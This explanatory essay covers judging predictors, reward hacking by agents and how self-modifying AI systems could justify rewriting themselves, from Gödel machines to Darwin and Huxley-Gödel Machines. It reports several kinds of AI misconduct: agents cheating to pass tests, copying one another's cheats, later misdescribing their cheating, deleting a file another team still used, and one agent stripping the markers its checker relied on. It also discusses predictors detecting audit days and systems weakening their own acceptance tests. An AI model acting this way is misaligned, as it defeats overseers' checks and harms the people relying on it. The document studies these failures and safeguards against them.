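A system that acts can also change its score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

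These rates do not show how much cheating raises a score, but *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. They cheated by, for example, searching for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's files. Explicit prohibitions and warnings reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more under some of these instructions.

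If a company counts every pass as a success, the judged loss in this study is 0.154 too low on average. Because cheating only makes the loss look lower, it adds at most b to the regret rate instead of 2b. But b has to be large enough for the model with the largest error, and cheating inflated some models' pass rates up to fivefold. Suppose one agent passes 50 per cent of its tasks but solves only 10 per cent, while another passes 40 per cent and solves 35 per cent. An aggregator that relies on passes will move towards the first agent and lose 0.25 more per task than it would with the second.

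Agents that see one another's work can spread a cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat pass the check. A meta-inductive system that trusted the score would also copy the cheat. But 34 per cent of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, so copying success does not explain all the cheating. Either way, one agent's cheat can lead many others to make the same error.

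Asking the agents whether they cheated is not a sufficient check. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models and asked them afterwards whether they had cheated. The models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

### Outside checks and their cost

The simplest way to restore the guarantee is to wait for the event, but that can take a long time. A new system has to wait 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, and about ten days to appear on a preliminary one that uses only questions from data series. A company choosing where to build a depot might have to wait years.

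It can also check a random sample of the judge's scores. Suppose that on each day it finds out the true losses with probability ε. On the days it checks, it records each predictor's loss as

judged loss + (true loss − judged loss)/ε,

and on other days it records the judged loss alone. On average, this record equals the true loss, however wrong the judge is. If the losses do not depend on which days the company has checked, the expected regret of exponential weighting with a suitable learning rate is at most

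2√(n ln N × (1 + b²(1/ε − 1))).

The table gives the bound on the regret rate for ten predictors when the judge is never off by more than 0.1.

| Days | True scores every day | Judge alone | Judge with one day in ten checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.234 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.211 | 0.032 |

With checks, the bound keeps falling as the record grows. If each check takes a person half an hour, checking takes about 50 hours over 1,000 days. With a worse judge, one that can be off by as much as 1, the bound after 1,000 days is 0.30, and the company would have to check more often to reduce it. The predictors must also have no way to detect which days the company will check, or they could perform well only on those days.

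A second judge is cheaper than a person, but correlated errors limit its value. If two judges each approve 10 per cent of bad plans, both will approve the same bad plan 1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, and 6.4 per cent of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

Human checks can fail too. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported from its records of agents' behaviour, but acknowledged that its automated search could have missed others. The AI Security Institute tested its automated monitor against cases people had identified, and still treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants opportunities to cheat in programming tasks, so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one. Someone has to build these traps in advance, and the traps catch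 only the kinds of cheating they were built for.

For some tasks, a program can check the result. Proof-checking software can confirm a mathematical proof, and a short program can confirm that a delivery route visits every shop before noon. These checks take little computation, but people still have to specify correctly what to check. For example, a route that passes the delivery check might still send the van over a bridge too weak to hold it.

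## Can a system justify changing its own prediction methods?

A system that writes its own code can reweight its predictors, add a new one, or rewrite the aggregator that combines them. The regret theorems cover reweighting, which an aggregator does routinely. They also cover a new predictor if the aggregator has reserved some weight for it. They do not cover a rewritten aggregator, because each bound applies only to the rule it was proved for.

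### Keeping the old method

Suppose the delivery system has written a new version of the weather predictor. It can combine both versions in a Bayesian mixture, with a starting weight of 0.99 on the old version and 0.01 on the new one. By the usual bound for such mixtures, the mixture's total logarithmic loss is at most 0.01 above the old version's and at most 4.6 above the new one's. Trying the new version therefore adds almost nothing to the system's loss, however bad the new version is. If the new version's loss is lower by 0.05 a day, it will have half the weight after 92 days and 99 per cent after 184.

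If the company deletes the old version, the system is no longer protected against doing much worse than that version would have. Suppose the company deletes it on day 184 to save computing time, and the roads then change so that the new version loses 0.5 a day more than the old one would have. After another 100 days, the system has lost 50 more than the old version would have. If the old version had stayed in the pool with its remaining 1 per cent, the extra loss over those days would have been at most 4.6.

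The company can treat a new aggregator the same way, by giving it a small weight in a mixture with the old one. The rule that mixes the two has to stay fixed, because the bound no longer holds if the system rewrites that rule too.

Sometimes the new aggregator also has a regret theorem. Suppose the system combines three predictors by exponential weighting under squared loss, and on day 100 it switches to Vovk's aggregating algorithm. The first rule's regret is at most 2.2 and the second's is at most 0.55, so the regret over the whole run is at most 2.75. Justifying this switch requires no assumption about deliveries. But each replacement adds another bound, because the new rule starts learning from scratch. A system that switched every ten days between rules as good as Vovk's could average 0.055 of regret a day indefinitely.

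Most programs that a system writes for itself will have no such theorem, so it needs some other reason to adopt them.

### Rewriting only on a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a machine that rewrites its own software when, and only when, it has proved that doing so now has higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is. One part of the software acts in the world and another searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial program, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that accounts for computing time. A rewrite can replace any of the software, including the part that searches for proofs.

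If the machine leaves its software as it is, it keeps searching, so the comparison includes every better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal. The proof must also account for all the later rewrites the new program will make, so the machine does not need a second proof about its rule for rewriting, a third about the rule behind that, and so on. But the result is relative to the axioms, which Schmidhuber assumes to be consistent, and to the initial proof search method.

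The machine could even adopt a new utility function if it proved that the new one was better according to the old one. If pressing a lever forever were the most rewarding behaviour, the machine might delete its proof searcher.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. It may fail to prove one because its axioms are too weak or because the proof takes too long to find. His initial search divides its time among proof-writing programs, and a program's share halves with each extra bit of length. If the program that finds the proof is 50 bits long, the search may take about 10<sup>15</sup> times as long as running that program alone.

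For a forecasting system, the bigger problem is the axioms about the environment. The delivery system might easily prove that a faster subroutine gives the same output as the old one. But to prove that a new rain model will forecast next month's deliveries better, it needs axioms about rain and traffic, and Hume's question then applies to those axioms. Schmidhuber answers doubts about formal proof in an uncertain world by adding the axioms of probability theory. The machine can use these to reason about uncertainty, but they contain no information about deliveries.

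The system can prove without such axioms that giving the new model a weight of 0.01 adds at most 0.01 to its total loss. Schmidhuber's rule would still reject the change, because it requires a proof of benefit or, in a relaxed version, a proof that the change does no harm. Accepting a small increase in loss is a better policy for a system meant to try new predictors.

### Löb's theorem and similar successors

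Proof-based rewriting has a further difficulty when the successor will also act on proofs. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In 1955, Martin Löb proved a related result about any such theory T and any sentence S. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's in four steps:

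1. Suppose T proves that if S is provable in T, then S is true.
2. Add "S is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that S is not provable in T.
3. If S is not provable in T, adding "S is false" cannot create a contradiction. The enlarged theory can prove this too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. Since "S is false" contradicts T, T proves S.

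A theory can therefore vouch for its own proofs of S only if it already proves S.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied this to systems that design their successors. Suppose a system sends a van over a bridge only after proving in T that the crossing is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule, but cannot list in advance every bridge the successor will meet. To approve the successor, it would have to reason that the successor will send a van across only when T proves the crossing safe, so the crossing will be safe. That requires T to prove, for every bridge, that if T proves the crossing safe, it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every bridge is safe, including those that would collapse.

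Despite the Löbian obstacle, a system can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory if its own theory proves that the weaker one is correct. But each generation then has to use a weaker theory than the last. With a chain of ten theories, each able to prove the next one correct, the system can replace itself only nine times.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but considered the underlying problem only partly solved. The obstacle does not block every rewrite. Schmidhuber's criterion compares two programs, so a machine can approve a faster program with identical outputs without proving that either program's future conclusions are true. A new method that reaches its own conclusions is harder to approve.

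One response is to stop requiring certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors. The paper sketches results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. Such an agent uses its own expectations to judge a successor, so its approval still depends on its prior.

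### Prices for unproved claims

A system considering rewriting its own code often cannot tell what the new code will do. For example, logic determines whether a planning program will finish a task within a billion steps, but running the program to find out may take too long. Ordinary probability theory offers little help because it requires an agent to give logically equivalent claims the same probability, even if nobody has worked out that they are equivalent.

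*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) uses an imaginary market to assign probabilities to such claims. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, and the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence it covers. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, so its price serves as a probability. The traders are programs that decide how much to buy or sell at each possible price.

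A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. These gains and losses cover every valuation of its shares that the theorem prover has not yet ruled out. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its trades grows no faster than some power of the number of days. The main result of *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) is that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover.

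The construction resembles a mixture of predictors:

1. List all the efficiently computable traders, and let one more into the market each day.
2. Give each trader a budget, and scale down or cancel any trade that could lose more than the budget allows.
3. Add up the trades, giving traders further down the list a rapidly shrinking share, so that their combined possible losses are finite.
4. Find prices at which the combined trade can gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

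For example, suppose one trader buys 0.7 − p shares in a sentence when its price is p, and sells if this number is negative. Another buys 0.4 − p shares. Together they buy 1.1 − 2p shares, which is zero at a price of 0.55. At that price, one trader can gain only at the other's expense. If the first trader's trades were three times as large, the price would be 0.625. Suitable prices always exist because each trader's purchases must change continuously with the price.

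The gains in step 4 add up to at most 1 over all days. If any single trader exploited the market, its share of the combined gains would grow without limit while the others' losses stayed limited, so the total would exceed 1. So no trader can exploit these prices. As in the proof for the Bayesian mixture, each member's fixed positive share limits how much better than the whole it can do.

### What self-trust covers

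Garrabrant and his co-authors also prove a self-trust theorem. Roughly, it says that the market's present price for a sentence, conditional on its future price for that sentence being above p, is at least about p. For example, if the market gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that next year's price for S will be above 0.9, it must give a probability of at least about 0.45 to the claim that the price will be above 0.9 and S is true.

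This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the market only predicts that its future conclusions will be about as reliable as their probabilities indicate, without proving that they will be correct. The approximation becomes exact only in the limit.

The theorem gives a system a reason to rely on the same algorithm after more computation, but not to replace it with another. The self-trust is also the market's own assessment, and a forecaster that grades itself by a proper loss already rates its own forecasts best. The no-exploitation criterion is a stronger reason to trust the algorithm, because a trader could profit from any systematic error the trader could detect efficiently.

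Like Schurz's long-run optimality, the criterion puts no limit on the prices for any fixed number of days, so a market could set every price to 0.5 for its first million days and still meet it. The construction is also impractically slow because it has to consider all the ways in which the sentences could be true or false, and 30 logically independent sentences allow more than a billion. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory provides no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. So a company could not use logical induction to decide tonight whether to install a new aggregator.

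### Testing promises of reward

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends this approach from beliefs to decisions. It does not assume that an agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. That assumption leads to contradictions when the agent's environment can contain a description of the agent, as when the agent considers its own code.

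In "A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality", a hypothesis recommends an option and predicts the reward for it. A rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations deliver the predicted rewards. It must also not overestimate its own rewards in the long run.

They show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Suppose a rewritten route planner starts with a wealth of 2 and promises a reward of 0.9 a day, but earns only 0.5. It loses 0.4 each time it wins the auction. After three days it has 0.8 left and can no longer bid 0.9. A planner that promises 0.6 and earns 0.6 keeps its wealth. Small further allowances let the failed planner try again at longer and longer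 intervals.

This theory is closer to what a self-modifying system needs than logical induction is, because the agent can treat a rewrite as one of its options and learns only the reward of the option it chose. The theory also covers agents that predict one another, and it includes proofs of which strategies such agents can settle on when they play games together. But its guarantees also hold only in the long run, and it requires the agent to test every hypothesis repeatedly, including disastrous ones, which is unacceptable if a single test could cause an irreversible loss.

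### Keeping variants that pass tests

Practical systems decide on rewrites by testing them. Schmidhuber and his colleagues built early systems of this kind using the success-story algorithm. At certain points during learning, the algorithm undid any self-modification that had not been followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests on programming tasks. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. It then repeats four steps:

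1. It chooses a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on up to 200 if it does well.
4. It adds the agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

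The language model and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive do not change. After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and had begun to try a problem several times and choose the best attempt.

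The archive has a purpose similar to the weight a mixture keeps on its old members. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A version of the system that kept only the latest agent did worse, and so did one in which the original agent made all the modifications. No theorem limits the archive's possible losses, but the researchers tested these agents in isolation, so a bad one did little harm.

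Part of the gain carried over to new conditions. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, where the original scored 14.2. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original agent. The agent had therefore probably not merely adapted to the tasks or model used in the search.

The researchers also found an agent that gamed its test. The language model sometimes made up a tool call and its result without using the tool, so they ran the system again to reduce this. Their checker looked for markers that the software added to genuine tool calls. That agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers, although the instructions forbade changing them. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating. The researchers had hidden the checker's code from the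 agents because gaming was more common when the agents could see it.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that scores well on tasks may still be poor at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44 for two earlier systems that judged agents by their own scores.

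Their own system instead uses the success rate of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A has passed 6 of 10 tests and its descendants have passed 20 of 60, while agent B has passed 4 of 10 and its descendants 36 of 60. A's clade has a success rate of 0.37 and B's has 0.57, so the system is more likely to modify B next, even though A itself has the better score. University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) explains that this gives credit for changes that help later improvements without immediately raising the score.

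The clade's success rate correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The researchers left out the results most closely tied to that descendant, so that the estimate did not include the score it was meant to predict. Both correlations weight each agent by the amount of test data behind its estimate. Without weighting, the SWE-bench correlation was only 0.51, so the advantage there is less certain.

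The table shows the percentage of tasks that each system's first and best agents solved.

| System | Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 tasks | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 40.0 | 56.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 tasks | 53.2 | 61.4 |
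| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Lite, 207 tasks not used in the search | 34.8 | 40.1 |

The two systems used different language models, so their rows are not directly comparable. In a test with the same models and starting agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7 per cent of the 60 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3 per cent. This two-task difference could easily be luck. The difference in computing time was clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231.

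Wang, Piękos and their co-authors prove that a system could make the same choices as a Gödel machine if it knew the true value of each clade. But they assume that only the final agent matters and that the system can repeat any test under the same conditions. Schmidhuber's machine runs only once, and a bad rewrite can have lasting effects. The theorem is therefore a better fit for developing a forecasting program on old data than for rewriting one that already controls the vans.

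### Rewriting the improver and the judge

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) opened more of these systems to revision by letting an agent rewrite the procedure it uses to propose improvements. Agents that had developed this procedure while working on paper review and robot reward design could then produce better agents for grading mathematics. The improved procedure accounted for nearly all of this benefit. The language model and the scoring method stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parent agents in the main experiments. The researchers do not consider self-accelerating improvement established.

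In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) went further and let the evaluators change. Their system divides its search into periods, and a single fixed evaluator grades all the agents within each period. At the end of a period, a new evaluator can replace the old one only by scoring higher on a separate set of cases with known answers, such as code changes that people have accepted or rejected. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from two evaluators are not comparable.

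If each evaluator's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy, the chosen evaluator is at most 2η less accurate than the one it replaces. For example, if measurements can be off by 0.03, a replacement could lower accuracy by up to 0.06. If the system remeasured every evaluator each time, these losses could add up over many replacements.

On DeepSWE, another programming test, the system's best agent solved 82.1 per cent of tasks that the search had not used, compared with 75.0 per cent for a system with a fixed evaluator. Programs checked these results. No such check exists for scientific writing, where the acceptance rate by AI reviewers rose from 21.8 to 40.5 per cent. The programming result is much better evidence of improvement, because AI judges can wrongly favour text by similar models.

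According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), another successor, the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), reached 78.3 per cent on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3 per cent on Polyglot. It used a newer language model, so we cannot tell from these scores how much of the gain came from a better way of choosing rewrites.

### When self-modification prevents learning

A system can rewrite itself repeatedly, improving its fit to past data each time, and end up unable to learn from that data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, describe a system that classifies cases by the sign of a polynomial and can raise the polynomial's degree. A higher degree never worsens the best possible fit. But with 200 days of records and a different temperature on each day, a polynomial of degree 199 in the temperature can match any pattern of late and punctual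 deliveries, so its perfect fit is no evidence about whether the delivery on day 201 will be late.

They measure this flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that a set of rules can classify in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d in one variable, it is d + 1. They prove that a self-modifying system keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the set of all rules it could reach has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that some fixed number of examples is enough to come close to the best reachable rule, whatever distribution the examples come from.

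Limiting the rules that a system considers at any one time is not enough, because a system that considers only one program at a time might still be able to rewrite itself into any program.

A system can still learn if the rules it can reach form a sequence of larger and larger sets, each with a finite VC dimension, and it requires more evidence before moving to a larger set. It loses only the guarantee that one number of examples is enough for all of the sets. An infinite pool of predictors weakens an aggregator's guarantee in the same way. The risk of failing to learn is greatest for a system that chooses its rewrites only by how well they fit the data.

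Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose that a system replace its program with a new one only if two conditions hold. The new program must belong to a family of limited flexibility that the designers fixed in advance, and it must reduce the error on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely gap between validation error and true error for any program in the family, and τ is the required reduction in true error. If the gaps for the old and new programs are both within ε, validation overstates the improvement by at most 2ε, so each accepted replacement reduces the true error by at least τ.

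This also limits the number of rewrites. If the first program has an error rate of 0.40, the best one in the family has 0.10, and τ is 0.02, the system can accept at most 15 rewrites.

With little data, the required margin is large. For a family of 1,000 programs and 95 per cent confidence, a standard bound gives an ε of 0.16 with 200 validation days. A rewrite must then reduce the error rate by 0.33 plus τ. With 10,000 days, 0.05 plus τ is enough. The calculation assumes that the days are independent and drawn from one unchanging distribution.

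The guarantee no longer holds if the system can rewrite the two conditions. Wang, Dorchen and Jin point out that a system rewarded for passing tests may gain by weakening them, and that any safeguard for the conditions would need its own safeguard. They do not claim to solve this regress. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies their result to human correction of AI systems. If rewrites can increase a system's flexibility without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer determine how it behaves in new cases.

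### What would justify a rewrite

The proof-based, market-based and test-based approaches rely on different assumptions.

| Approach | What it takes for granted | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Consistent axioms that describe the machine and its environment correctly | A rewrite whose benefit follows from the axioms |
| Logical induction | A reliable theorem prover and unlimited time | Relying on the same algorithm's later conclusions |
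| Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines | Repeatable tests, correct scores, and future tasks similar to the tested ones | Using a variant for tasks of that kind |

Under all of these approaches, the system must make assumptions about future deliveries to claim that a new method will forecast them better. The mixture avoids these assumptions only by keeping the old method and supporting the weaker claim that the new one cannot do much harm.

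The evidence needed depends on the rewrite. If the new code only has to do the same thing faster, a proof that its outputs are identical is enough. A new aggregator with its own regret theorem is also justified without a trial, as long as the system does not switch aggregators too often. Adding a new predictor requires only some reserved weight and enough computing time to run it.

Any other replacement needs a trial on new outcomes. The company can run the new aggregator in the background each evening while people keep using the old one's forecasts. Suppose the daily difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the new one is better by 0.02 on average. If the days are independent, it takes 400 days for the standard error of the average difference to fall to 0.01, half the gain.

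Even that record is weak evidence if the system chose the new aggregator because it did best over the same 400 days. If the system had compared 1,000 candidates with independent results, none better than the old aggregator, the luckiest would still have led by about 0.03 a day. The company should use one period to choose the candidate and a later one to test it. Some developers already separate selection from testing. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes a system called AIDE<sup>2</sup> that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

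A successful trial supports using the new aggregator, but it is little evidence of whether that aggregator will write good successors, since an agent's score correlates only weakly with its descendants' quality. Each later rewrite therefore needs its own trial. The system must also be unable to edit the delivery log, the hidden tests or the rule for accepting rewrites, because it could otherwise pass by changing them. After the switch, the company can keep the old aggregator running and return to it if the new one starts to lose more. This does not protect against a rewrite whose first serious error is irreversible, such as sending a van over an unsafe bridge. For decisions that risk such errors, the new version should need approval from the dispatcher or a separate safety check that it cannot change.
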